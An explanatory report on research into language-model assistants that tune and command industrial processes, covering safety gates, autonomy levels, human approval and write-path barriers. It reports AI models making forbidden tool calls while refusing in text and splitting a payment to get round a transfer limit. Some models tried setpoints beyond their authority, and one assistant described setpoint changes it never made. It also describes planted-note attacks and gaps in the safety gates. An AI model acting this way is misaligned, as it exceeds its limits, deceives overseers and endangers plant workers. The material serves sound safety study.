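Current models can choose process settings well when they get quick feedback. *Closed-loop weld lobe development in resistance spot welding using large language models* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to find the range of settings that produces good welds. Each model chose 30 trial welds in a virtual laboratory built from published data. On a scale where 1 is an exact match between the predicted and true ranges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.90, GPT-5.6 0.82 and Gemma 0.70. Two specialised machine-learning methods scored 0.87 and 0.77. The models had two advantages that are often missing on a running production line: they saw the result of each weld before choosing the next, and bad welds had no consequences.

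### How permitted steps can spoil a batch

Suppose a factory bakes dog biscuits in a tunnel oven. The biscuits can go mouldy if they contain more than 10% moisture. The assistant may set the oven temperature between 140 and 160 °C and the baking time between 25 and 35 minutes, but it may change them by at most 2 °C and one minute at a time. Each 2 °C reduction leaves an extra 0.30 percentage points of moisture in the biscuits, and each minute less in the oven leaves an extra 0.25.

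A supervisor asks the assistant to save gas and increase output. It makes four changes, half an hour apart.

| Time | Oven temperature | Baking time | Moisture after baking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 150 °C | 30 minutes | 8.00% |
| 08:30 | 148 °C | 29 minutes | 8.55% |
| 09:00 | 146 °C | 28 minutes | 9.10% |
| 09:30 | 144 °C | 27 minutes | 9.65% |
| 10:00 | 142 °C | 26 minutes | 10.20% |

Every step is small enough, and both final values are within their ranges. Moisture exceeds the limit only when the two changes are combined. Lowering the temperature alone (142 °C for 30 minutes) gives 9.2% moisture, and shortening the time alone (150 °C for 26 minutes) gives 9.0%.

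The laboratory takes a sample every three hours and needs four hours to test it. At noon, the result of the 08:00 sample is a reassuring 8%. The first result to show the problem is from the 11:00 sample and arrives at 15:00. By then, the oven has been making damp biscuits for about four and a half hours at a tonne an hour, so the factory has to scrap or rebake about four and a half tonnes.

An attacker could cause the same loss by planting a line in a recipe document that recommends a cooler, shorter bake.

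### Five accepted changes and an empty vessel

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports something similar in a much larger simulation. It used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant whose vessels affect one another through recycled material. The assistant could change nine setpoints, switch on control functions that engineers had prepared, or run prepared procedures. Before each change, a safety gate simulated the plant six hours ahead.

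In one run, the composition of the raw material fluctuated in a way that the ordinary controllers could handle, so the assistant should have done nothing. Instead, the model GLM-5.2 diagnosed several faults at once and made five changes between hours 4.0 and 9.6, including a 25% production cut and new reactor setpoints. The gate checked each change separately and accepted all five. Together, they caused a slow swing in the liquid levels that drained one vessel, and an interlock stopped the plant at hour 16.5, almost seven hours after the last change. The gate's six-hour forecast was too short to show the damage.

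Only three shutdowns like this occurred in 156 runs across four model configurations. The assistants also prevented many other shutdowns. With only the basic controllers, 15 of 39 runs ended in a shutdown, while none did when Claude Sonnet 5 supervised the controllers at high reasoning effort. But conventional advanced control also prevented every shutdown and produced 12% more than Claude did.

Needless changes were far more common. The assistants intervened in 40 of 60 runs that required no action, even though their instructions called for restraint and they had an exact forecast of what would happen if they did nothing.

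The assistants could also overlook poor quality while the plant ran safely. In one scenario, the share of one component in the product had to fall from 54% to 40%. The assistant received both the new target and the measured value, but in all three runs it did nothing, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. When Alhazmi added a line stating the difference between the two numbers, the error fell to 0.2 points.

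A permitted setpoint can speed up a failure. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a leak from a drum of liquid in a different chemical plant. An assistant without a safety gate responded by lowering the setpoint for the drum's level, so the controller drained the drum faster. The plant shut down about 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes when no assistant intervened.

### A distillation column under four kinds of control

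*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a safety gate for process tuning. A distillation column separates a mixture by boiling it, so the lighter component rises and the heavier one collects at the bottom. In the simulated column, the top product had to contain 99% of the lighter component and the bottom product only 1%.

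Two flows control these purities. Returning more condensed liquid to the top makes the top product purer, and boiling more liquid at the bottom makes the bottom product purer. Each flow also affects the other product. Engineers measure this with the relative gain:

λ = (effect of the top flow on top purity with the bottom flow fixed) ÷ (the same effect while the bottom controller holds bottom purity constant)

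λ is 1 when the two controls are independent, and in this column it was about 36. A change that would raise the top purity by 3.6 percentage points on its own raises it by only 0.1 once the bottom controller has reacted. A person or model that evaluates each setpoint separately will therefore mispredict the result.

Rosenthal compared four set-ups on the same column:

1. Simple controllers of the common PID type hold fixed purity targets.
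2. Model-predictive control (MPC), which plans its moves with a mathematical model of the column, holds the same targets.
3. An assistant chooses new purity targets every five minutes, and the MPC carries them out.
4. The third set-up runs with a safety gate between the assistant and the MPC.

In each five-minute cycle, a program gave the column's readings to the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model returned two purity targets and a reason for them. Fixed rules rejected impossible pairs and allowed up to two revisions.

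In the fourth set-up, the gate then copied the simulated column and ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets. It checked the result against nine constraints on the purities, liquid levels, flows and control equipment. If the copy broke any of them, the gate blocked the proposal and kept the last target it had accepted. If it had not yet accepted a target, the run ended.

### Better at reaching targets, worse at holding them

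Rosenthal scored each run by adding up how far the purities were from the operator's targets over time:

error = ∫ |actual purity − target purity| dt

Being off by 0.01 for ten minutes adds 0.1 to the error. He tested 16 combinations of feed rate and composition and compared the 95th percentile of the errors, so the ratios in the table describe bad runs rather than typical ones. A ratio below 1 means the assistant did better.

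| Task | Ungated assistant's error divided by MPC's | Upper confidence limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the target from an unusual starting point | 0.351 | 0.361 |
| Hold the target after the feed changes | 10.18 | 16.03 |

The assistant's error was about a third of the MPC's on the first task and ten times the MPC's on the second. This fits MPC's use of a linear model of the column, which becomes less accurate far from the conditions it was built for. A supervisor can help there by choosing new targets, but changing the targets mostly interferes with control where the model is accurate.

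The second result is stronger because about 416 of the assistant's 800 runs on the first task failed before finishing. The ratio presumably leaves them out, since a run that stops early has no complete score. Rosenthal also tested only an MPC with fixed settings, not more advanced versions that adapt to unusual conditions. A second model, Nemotron-3-Super, completed only 33 of 800 runs on the first task. On the second task, its error was 1.7 to 2 times the MPC's, so the disadvantage depends heavily on the model.

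Even at the column's normal operating point, the assistant often increased the error. After a 20% increase in feed, the MPC alone had an error of 0.013; with the assistant supervising it, the median error was 0.133. The simple controllers alone had an error of 0.33, which rose to a median of 1.02 with the assistant.

### When the target drifts with the fault

In some of the worst runs, a change in the feed pushed the product away from its target purity, and the model treated the new purity as the target instead of correcting the deviation. The product then drifted a little further, and the model moved the target again. This happened in six of ten runs at one operating point and five of ten at another. In one run without the gate, the lighter component reached 69% of the bottom product instead of the intended 1%.

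The gate could not stop this drift at the start, because each early proposal was stable for the next 30 minutes and satisfied all nine constraints. The danger came from the sequence of later proposals, and the gate began to block these only when the column approached a limit. By then the last accepted target had drifted, so the gate held the column at a bad value. This limited the damage but did not bring the product back to its target within the hour.

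Containment still greatly reduced the errors. At the operating point with the most drift, the gate cut the median error from 6.4 to 0.49 and the 95th percentile from 11.5 to 0.77.

Changing the model's instructions worked better. The original prompt told the model to minimise the error without making clear that this meant holding the operator's target. Rosenthal added one instruction to clarify this, and the drift disappeared in all ten runs at each of the two points. At the worst point, the error fell to 0.126 even without the gate. This is good evidence that the ambiguous wording caused the drift, but it does not show that a prompt can replace a gate. A prompt written to fix one known mistake may not prevent others, and an attacker could try to override it.

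### What the gate's 590 interventions did

In the main test, which covered 200 runs, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. Of those, 534 broke the upper limit on top purity. Engineers can set such a limit because excessive purity wastes energy. Rosenthal had set it at exactly 99%, which was also the operator's target. When the MPC corrected a disturbance, the purity often settled between 0.004 and 0.063 percentage points above 99%, and the gate counted that as a violation.

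Rosenthal also sorted the 590 interventions by their effect.

| Effect of the intervention | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced an off-target proposal with the operator's target | 318 |
| Blocked the operator's target and replaced it with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run because there was no earlier target to use | 51 |

Rosenthal describes the 318 replaced proposals as actively harmful. At least 262 of them must also be among the 534 cases caused by the limit, because only 56 interventions had another trigger. The gate therefore often blocked a bad proposal because the target happened to lie on a limit.

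At the normal operating point, this accident sometimes improved control because the gate, like ConfGuard, took the decision away from the model. In three of the five test scenarios, the gate blocked 11 of the assistant's 12 proposals in every run and held the operator's original target. The error fell from 0.198 to 0.061 in one of these scenarios and from 0.013 to 0.007 in another, and stayed the same in the third.

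The same limit made the column unusable at an operating point with a low feed rate, where the ungated assistant had shown none of the drift. With the gate, all 50 runs ended at the first proposal, which was the operator's own target, because the forecast purity exceeded the limit by less than 0.05 percentage points. Rosenthal suggests setting targets slightly inside the limits, with a margin based on how far the purity normally overshoots, but he did not test this.

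All these results come from one researcher and one simulated column, and the gate was tested with only one model. The gate's forecast started from an exact copy of the column, whereas a real plant has imperfect sensors and an approximate simulator. The tests also had no attacker. Someone who understood the gate could try to imitate the drift on purpose, much like the slow attacks on ConfGuard.

### Is the advice admissible?

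A simulation can show that a proposal keeps the column within its limits, but not whether the assistant relied on a faulty sensor or skipped a required procedure. ADMITBench, the evaluation method from Misra and colleagues, covers these questions too. The assistant has to submit a structured record of its proposed action, which must pass five checks:

- The record is complete and valid.
- The evidence is current and comes from a trusted source.
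- The assistant has recognised the relevant hazard, or has passed the decision to someone else.
- The action is within the assistant's authority and follows the plant's procedures.
- A simulation or fixed rule predicts no unacceptable physical consequences.

A proposal that fails any check gets no overall score, so a persuasive explanation cannot make up for a missing safety step. The plant's engineers, not the assistant, decide how far ahead the last check extends. The first version includes a chemical reactor and a distillation column. In one column case, the assistant lacks the authority to intervene, and the only acceptable response is to alert a person.

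ADMITBench came out in August 2026 without any results for language models, so on its own it doesn't show how often their process advice is admissible. Vyas and Mercangöz, who helped create ADMITBench, later applied its checks to four small models in their simulated chemical plant. They used 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which ended in a shutdown when no assistant intervened. The table shows how many ended in a shutdown with each kind of gate.

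| Model | No gate | Second call to the same model | Simulation only | First four ADMIT checks | All five ADMIT checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The assistants prevented most of the shutdowns even without a gate, largely by starting a spare pump when the main one failed. The checks clearly helped only the smallest model. Llama did nothing without a gate in the four scenarios where a single pump failed, but started the spare pump within two and a half minutes when the first four checks were in place. Part of that improvement may have come from the structured form it had to fill in.

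A gate helped GPT-5 nano more in a separate test, where the model could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. Nine scenarios ended in a shutdown without a gate. That number fell to five with either simulation or the first four checks, but rose to eleven when a second call to the same model reviewed each proposal. The gates may have mattered more in this test because more frequent decisions give an assistant more chances to make a harmful change, but the two tests also differed in how the system diagnosed faults and gave feedback.

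Each combination ran only once, so differences of one or two shutdowns mean little. The simulation also paused while the assistant and gate worked. With all five checks, decisions took 99 to 398 seconds on average, and a real fault would have kept developing in that time.

A gate can't approve a good action when none is available. In four scenarios, the column's cooling failed, and no single action that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could keep the plant within its limits. The right response was to alert a person, who might then order a controlled shutdown. If managers judged the assistant only by the number of shutdowns, they would count such a shutdown as a failure.

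## How the risk grows with the assistant's autonomy

If an assistant can only report that a cooling system has failed, a person still decides whether to shut down the plant. An assistant with more authority could start the shutdown itself, rightly or wrongly. The assistant's autonomy level, meaning how much it may do without a person involved, determines who can stop a bad command and whether they can do so before it reaches the machine.

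### What an attacker gains at each level

The table shows the five levels for an assistant on line 2, assuming that an attacker controls the assistant's output, for example through a planted maintenance note.

| Autonomy level | What the assistant may do | What the attacker gains | Who or what can still stop a bad command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Look up and display speeds, alarms and work orders | Process data, and a way to hide or misreport a reading | The assistant sends no commands, so a misled person would have to give one |
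| Advising | Recommend a speed or a repair | Influence over staff who trust the advice | The operator or technician who would carry it out |
| Acting after approval | Prepare a command that runs once a person approves it | Harmful commands that need only one click | The person approving, then any safety gate |
| Acting within limits | Change the belt speed between, say, 0.40 and 0.55 metres per second | Any command inside the limits, at any time | The safety gate, or an operator who notices the effect |
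| Acting unsupervised | Use all its tools freely | Everything the assistant's account can do | An operator who notices the effect |

Interlocks and the safety system protect the line at every level of autonomy, as long as the assistant cannot change them. The risk grows most when the assistant moves from acting after approval to acting on its own within limits, because people can then respond only to commands that have already reached the PLC.

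The assistant's level of autonomy also has to match what the software can technically do. If staff use an assistant only for advice but its login has write permission, a planted note could trigger a tool call that nobody expected. An approval button may not help if it is part of the same program as the assistant, because an intruder who controls that program could skip it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out.

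### How tool access differs from autonomy

The PLC programming assistant that Kersting and Benndorf demonstrated on a disc-sorting plant has four levels of tool access:

1. The assistant answers questions in text.
2. It writes code and displays it in the chat when the engineer asks.
3. The engineer triggers compilation, which checks the code for errors.
4. The engineer confirms that the program should go to the PLC.

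These tool-access levels describe how close the assistant's work gets to the machine, whereas autonomy levels describe how much a person has to do along the way. The first two tool-access levels count as advising. Compilation uses a tool with the engineer's permission but does not affect the machine, so only deployment counts as acting in the plant after approval. No tool-access level corresponds to acting within limits or acting unsupervised, because the engineer starts every step.

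The fourth level still gives the assistant a lot of influence, because a person who approves a program has to judge everything the PLC will do until the next update, rather than the single number in a setpoint. Successful compilation helps little with this judgment. Kersting and Benndorf point out that checking whether a program works correctly requires hardware tests or expert review.

### A simple estimate of the expected loss

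A plant can estimate the yearly cost of an assistant's mistakes with one multiplication:

expected loss = commands × share harmful × share not caught × cost of each harmful command

Suppose the assistant on line 2 issues 50 commands on each of 250 working days, or 12,500 a year. One in a thousand is harmful, and each harmful command that gets through costs $100,000. All these numbers are invented.

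| Protection | Harmful commands that get through in a year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | $1,250,000 |
| People catch 90% | 1.25 | $125,000 |
| People catch 90%, and limits catch 95% of the rest | 0.0625 (one every 16 years) | $6,250 |

If the plant keeps the limits but drops human approval, the expected loss rises tenfold to $62,500. The assistant would probably also issue more commands, since it wouldn't have to wait for approval. If it adjusted a setpoint every five minutes, day and night, it would issue about 105,000 commands a year. With the same limits and error rate, the expected loss would be about $526,000.

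### Why the estimate fails under attack

The formula treats harmful commands as random accidents, but an attacker can choose when to cause one. Stopping a tunnel oven costs little when it is empty and much more when it is full of bread, so an average cost of $100,000 is a poor estimate of the cost of a deliberate stop. The share of harmful commands also depends on how often the attacker tries. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of getting past both protections, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, unless someone notices the failures and intervenes.

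Even the $6,250 figure assumes that the two protections fail independently, so that limits catch 95% of the commands that people miss. But an attacker can look for a command that gets past both, such as a belt speed of 0.55 metres per second when the labelling machine is running slowly. That speed is within the limits and looks ordinary to a busy supervisor.

A false document can also mislead both the model and the person checking it. If a planted note claims that a bearing has overheated, the supervisor may check the assistant's request against the same note, in which case the second check adds almost no protection. For deliberate attacks, estimating the most harm a permitted command could do is therefore more useful than multiplying average catch rates.

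### What agents with access to a controller have achieved

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents could turn access to a PLC into a lasting harmful condition. The tests used four real commercial PLC models, which controlled simulated tanks and heaters. A run counted as successful only if the harmful condition lasted 30 seconds.

The agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs (31%). GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs (79%), and the other four models each succeeded in 10% to 31% of theirs. At least one run succeeded for each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process, but GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three attempts for only nine of them.

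In 103 runs, the agent never changed a value that affected the process. It succeeded in 55% of the 137 runs in which it did. This rate may be more relevant to a factory assistant, which might already be able to change such values. It also shows that a harmful write does not guarantee lasting harm, because the control program may counteract it or the process may be hard to steer.

In matched sets of 90 runs, the agents' success rate after a relevant change rose from 44% to 64% when they had fuller process data. Assistants that tune a process need both detailed data and write access, so the more useful an assistant is for tuning, the more an attacker gains by taking it over.

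Zhou and colleagues did not test whether an operator would have intervened or whether equipment would have broken. Townsend reports that the agents in Booz Allen's October 2026 tests, which did move physical equipment, also adapted when something blocked them. Neither group tested a hijacked factory assistant, so the results show what an agent can do with access to controllers, but not how easily an attacker could take over an assistant.

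### How often people catch a dangerous command

The estimate for line 2 assumed that people catch 90% of harmful commands. Good measurements from control rooms are hard to find, but recent results from software development suggest a much lower figure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used a coding assistant that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

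Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, and line 2 generates 50 requests in a day. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

If people caught 13.6% of the harmful commands on line 2, the expected loss would be $1.08 million instead of $125,000 without limits, and $54,000 instead of $6,250 with them. The experiment also shows that protections can fail together without an attacker. People rejected 15% of the commands that the automatic check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so adding human review to the check would have stopped only six of the 116 missed commands.

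Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in that check comparing well. The testers also worked in a test environment, where approving a bad command did no damage. A line operator may pay closer attention when approving a bad command could injure a colleague. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

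But ordinary users also seem to approve requests out of habit. They accept 97% of the coding assistant's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. Most requests are probably harmless, so the 97% does not by itself show carelessness. The 2026 study *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that human review had contributed to the harm in 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests.

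### Why people approve bad advice

Approval fatigue sets in when people get so many requests that they stop reading them. People also tend to trust a system that is usually right, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers call this automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this bias has led people in aviation and monitoring jobs to overlook problems that an automated system missed and to follow its wrong advice.

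The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

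Experience helped, but the experts still got more than half of these cases wrong. A maintenance assistant that has given good advice for six months might affect technicians similarly. The percentages won't apply to a factory, where technicians can often inspect the machine and wrong suggestions may be much rarer.

Some requests also leave out what the person needs to know. In 31 of the reports on damaged files, the request showed the command but not its effect. On line 2, "set belt speed to 0.60" is just as uninformative if the operator can't see how full the buffer is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human approval is meaningful only if people can see, independently of the agent, what is happening. If the buffer count comes from the assistant, an attacker who controls the assistant can falsify it.

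Human oversight might work better if assistants made fewer and better requests for approval. Users of Anthropic's coding assistant rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people look more closely at a whole plan, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget and describes how a guard that sends people 500 actions a day can produce worse results than one that sends five. This conclusion comes from modelling, not from observing reviewers.

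In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than ordinary approval requests did. Participants could allow a kind of action, forbid it or have the agent ask each time, and they chose to be asked in 114 of 140 rules. Agents then carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task, 133 of them with participants' approval. However, forbidding access to private data would have blocked all unwanted access without blocking any necessary actions. A plant might likewise forbid an assistant from resetting a safety controller, so that nobody has to make that decision at the end of a night shift.

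### Seconds for a conveyor, hours for a vessel

Even an attentive operator might need two minutes to read a request, check the line and decide. The table compares those two minutes with examples from earlier sections.

| Situation | Time available | Could the operator step in afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Line 2 speeds up with 18 of 20 buffer places taken | 12 seconds until the buffer is full | No |
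| The labelling machine stops while the belt runs at 0.6 metres per second | 20 seconds until an empty buffer is full | No |
| An assistant makes a leak from a simulated drum worse | About 23 minutes from the start of the run to shutdown | Yes, if someone notices early |
| Five accepted changes slowly drain a simulated vessel | Almost seven hours from the last change to shutdown | Yes, if someone recognises the cause |

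Requiring approval avoids the time limit in the first case, because the belt keeps its old speed until the operator decides. Waiting reduces production slightly but doesn't cause a jam. However, the machine's state can change while the operator is deciding. For example, a nearly empty buffer may be nearly full by the time they press the button, so the system has to check the state again before it sends the command.

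Waiting for human approval is more dangerous when a fault is already developing. If a cooling pump fails, the assistant's request to start the spare may go unanswered while the operator deals with other alarms, and the delay may allow damage that the spare would have prevented.

Approval also takes staff time. At two minutes each, the 50 daily commands on line 2 require an hour and 40 minutes of review. An assistant that proposed a change every five minutes around the clock would need more than nine and a half hours a day. A plant would have to assign someone to this work or accept that people will approve requests without checking them.

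Attackers can move faster than a careful review. Booz Allen's agents reached the control network in 16 minutes, about half the time that Arunkumar and colleagues allowed a maintenance planner for one suspicious case. In PLCBench, 115 runs produced an abnormal condition that lasted five seconds, but 40 of these never reached the 30-second goal. Some attacks therefore leave a visible warning before they succeed, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure how quickly an operator would have to respond.

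### When the assistant refuses but acts anyway

When an assistant can only read data or give advice, refusing a dangerous request in the chat is enough, because the assistant can't carry out the request itself. An assistant with tools can refuse in text and still output the tool call, so the supervisor who made the request may be wrongly reassured by the refusal.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models with simulated tools in six fields, including medicine, finance and computer infrastructure. Most requests used manipulative wording to try to get the model to perform a forbidden action. Some standing instructions were neutral, some urged caution and others encouraged the model to use its tools. The tests produced 17,420 usable results.

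With the cautious instructions, the models still both refused and made a forbidden call in 219 cases, about 5% of the attacks. The rate was much higher for some models when the instructions encouraged tool use. GPT-5.2 then refused 266 times but made a forbidden call in 211 of those cases (79%), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of its refusals.

The researchers scored the final written answer, so a model may have looked up private data first and then declined to reveal it. This could be harmless in an office if nobody sees the data, but on line 2 the belt would already have moved by the time the refusal appeared.

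Blocking the forbidden calls prevented some leaks but did not measurably reduce how often the models attempted them, though the test could have missed a reduction of less than about ten percentage points. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified a request as an attempt to manipulate it but still tried to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would handle permissions. The controls blocked it. A factory assistant that relied on interlocks in this way would be safe only if every dangerous command had an interlock.

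Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, found a similar gap with simulated bank transfers. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger amounts. Llama 3.1 70B never broke the rules in its text answers. When it had a transfer tool, it attempted or made prohibited transfers in 63% of ordinary cases and in 85% of cases that described the transfer as something like an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B broke the rules in up to 18% of text answers, although the abstract says that both models complied perfectly.

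In one example, a model refused in chat to transfer $2,000 but sent two payments of $1,000 when it had a payment tool. Nobody had asked it to get around the transfer limit. An assistant allowed to change an oven's temperature by only 2 °C at a time could similarly get around that limit by making two changes in a row.

A model's refusal rate in chat is also a poor way to choose between products. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 70B both refused about three-quarters of harmful requests in chat. When they had tools and ordinary instructions, Qwen made an unsafe tool call for 52% of the requests it had refused in chat, compared with 23% for Llama. A safety reminder lowered Qwen's figure only to 39%.

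Training a model to refuse in text does not reliably fix this. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that such training sometimes carried over to tool calls, but two of the models also stopped making calls for harmless requests. These experiments mostly used now-outdated models, and none involved factory equipment. Instead of relying on their percentages, a plant can test its own assistant and check the tool calls rather than the replies.

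### The case for more autonomy

If people approve most bad commands, taking people out of routine decisions may do little harm. It could even help, because an automatic check does not become less careful after 50 requests, as a tired person might. Among coding sessions that Anthropic had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not clearly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with an automatic check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and a model graded the harm, so the difference may have other causes.

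More autonomy also allows a faster response. The assistants in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation started a spare pump by themselves. At a plant with one operator on the night shift, this could prevent damage while the operator is busy elsewhere.

Staff shortages strengthen the argument. Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim (2026) note in *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing* that automation can ease skill shortages, though it adapts less well to unexpected situations. Kersting and Benndorf cite another system that reduced the engineering work for control programs by 94% to 96%. But that work happens before the machine runs, so the savings don't require an assistant that acts unsupervised in production.

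People can also supervise without approving every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic found experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted agents more often. Supervising by interruption could suit a slow process such as the draining vessel, but it would not protect a conveyor that can jam in 12 seconds.

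Speed is a reason for automation in general, and a language model is often not the best kind. A fixed rule can start a spare pump within a second, and a planted note cannot change its response. Conventional advanced control also outperformed the assistants in Alhazmi's simulated plant. A language model is more useful for faults that engineers did not anticipate, but those faults also have no tested response, so a mistake is harder to catch.

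## Barriers between the assistant and the machine

Models sometimes output dangerous commands and people often approve them, so a plant also needs barriers that don't depend on the model or on human approval. The natural place for these is the write path. If every command from the assistant has to go through one program before it reaches the programmable logic controller (PLC), that program can refuse the dangerous ones.

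### One command on line 2

Suppose a supervisor asks for more output, and the assistant proposes raising line 2's belt speed from 0.50 to 0.55 metres per second. The table shows how a well-built write path handles this command at each stage, using invented limits.

| Step | What it stops | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant has its own account with minimum permissions | Commands to other lines or to the safety controller | Commands sent through someone else's account |
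| 2. For this task, it may change only the belt speed | A change to the labelling machine's settings | Any belt speed |
| 3. The speed must be between 0.40 and 0.55 | 1.67 metres per second from a misread manual | 0.55 at a bad moment |
| 4. One command may change it by at most 0.05 | A jump from 0.40 to 0.55 | Several small steps |
| 5. The total change may be at most 0.08 in an hour and 0.10 in a shift | Small steps that add up | A slow drift that resumes in the next shift |
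| 6. Ten minutes must pass between changes | Rapid switching between speeds | Harm that takes longer than that to appear |
| 7. No operator has changed the speed in the last 30 minutes | Undoing an operator's recent decision to slow the belt | Undoing an older decision |
| 8. The guards are closed, the labelling machine is running and the buffer is at most half full | Speeding up when the buffer is nearly full | Dangers that no sensor measures |
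| 9. After writing, the gate reads the setpoint back | A failed write that nobody notices | A belt that slips and runs at another speed |
| 10. The gate logs the command, whether accepted or refused | Nothing, but investigators can find the cause | – |

The proposed speed passes the first seven steps if nobody has changed the belt recently, so the decision depends on the machine state.

Permissions work best when the PLC's own OPC UA server enforces them, because they still apply if an intruder bypasses the gate. The assistant needs its own account. If it shares the operators' login, the server can't give it fewer rights than they have, and the PLC's log can't show whether the assistant or an operator made a change.

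The dog biscuits in the tunnel oven became too damp after the assistant made four small changes. A cumulative limit would have prevented this. If the total change had been limited to 4 °C and two minutes, the assistant would have had to stop at 146 °C and 28 minutes, when the moisture was still 9.10%. An hourly limit alone would only have slowed the changes.

### Fourteen runs at a working plant

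Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested a similar write path on a real air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber, as similar systems do for industrial dry rooms. A PLC controls its commercial dehumidifier, chiller and air handler, and several research groups use the plant every day.

The gate checked whether the run allowed the setpoint, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed anything. It then applied limits on the size of each change, the change per hour, the total change and the time between changes. If the command passed, the gate wrote the value, read it back and recorded the result.

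In each run, the assistant was allowed to change one setpoint. In eight runs, it had to raise the dew point (a measure of moisture) of the air leaving the chamber by changing a humidity setpoint. In the other six, it had to raise the chamber temperature by about 0.6 °C by changing the supply air temperature. The researchers told it the goal but not which setpoint it could use, so it had to learn the limits from the gate's refusals.

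The assistant reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs reached it 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs took about an hour. The other two temperature runs started after daytime experiments had warmed the chamber, so they do not show whether the target was reachable.

The gate refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen tried to change a setpoint that was off limits in that run, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one was too large a step. The refusal rate was high partly because the test did not tell the assistant what it could change, as a plant normally would. But 11 of the 15 off-limits commands concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's notes recommend adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. An assistant can therefore exceed its authority by following sensible engineering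 advice, even without an attacker.

The assistant's account of its work was much less reliable than the gate's log. In at least four runs, it reported setpoint changes that it had not made. In one of these runs, it sent no command for three hours and ten minutes, but its replies from that period described five changes and gave read-back values for four of them. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it attributed the difference to the plant.

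Joo and Kim also measured the share of factual claims in each run that were unsupported by the data the model had just received. The share ranged from 24% to 68% with GLM-5.2, a large model with downloadable weights, and from 4% to 19% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked the plant's readings before every reply. They conclude that the gate's log should be the record of what happened, rather than the assistant's account.

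These runs are the best available evidence that a write path of this kind can work on industrial equipment, but they leave much of it untested. Nobody attacked the assistant or changed a setpoint by hand during a run, so the check for recent human action never had to block anything. The paper doesn't describe a separate account for the assistant or a check of the wider machine state. The gate covers only the assistant's commands, and operators can still change setpoints directly through the plant's supervisory software.

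### Permissions in the control software

A plant can also build the barrier into the software that already runs a machine. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, did this with a vacuum coating machine that makes mirrors from alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon, each a few nanometres thick. The assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 5 and later Claude Fable 5.1, wrote the machine's recipes and submitted them through an MCP server.

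The server offers 17 tools in three tiers: reading the machine's data, running recipes and commanding devices directly. The control software limits the assistant in five ways:

1. A licence setting determines whether the assistant's server can start at all.
2. The assistant's access key carries one of the three tiers.
3. Site-wide ceilings can lower the tier of every key.
4. The software checks each command against the key's tier again when it arrives.
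5. The interlocks that apply to the operator panels also apply to the assistant.

In these tests, the assistant had middle-tier access, so it could run recipes but not operate a power supply directly. Its workstation could read the state of the vacuum system but not command it, because a separate PLC controlled the vacuum.

Penkov and colleagues describe how the five mechanisms in their safety layer work, but they state that the layer "has not been tested against deliberate attempts to break it" and do not claim that it would resist a determined attacker. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, though the paper lists 16 defects found during the work, seven of them in that software or its configuration.

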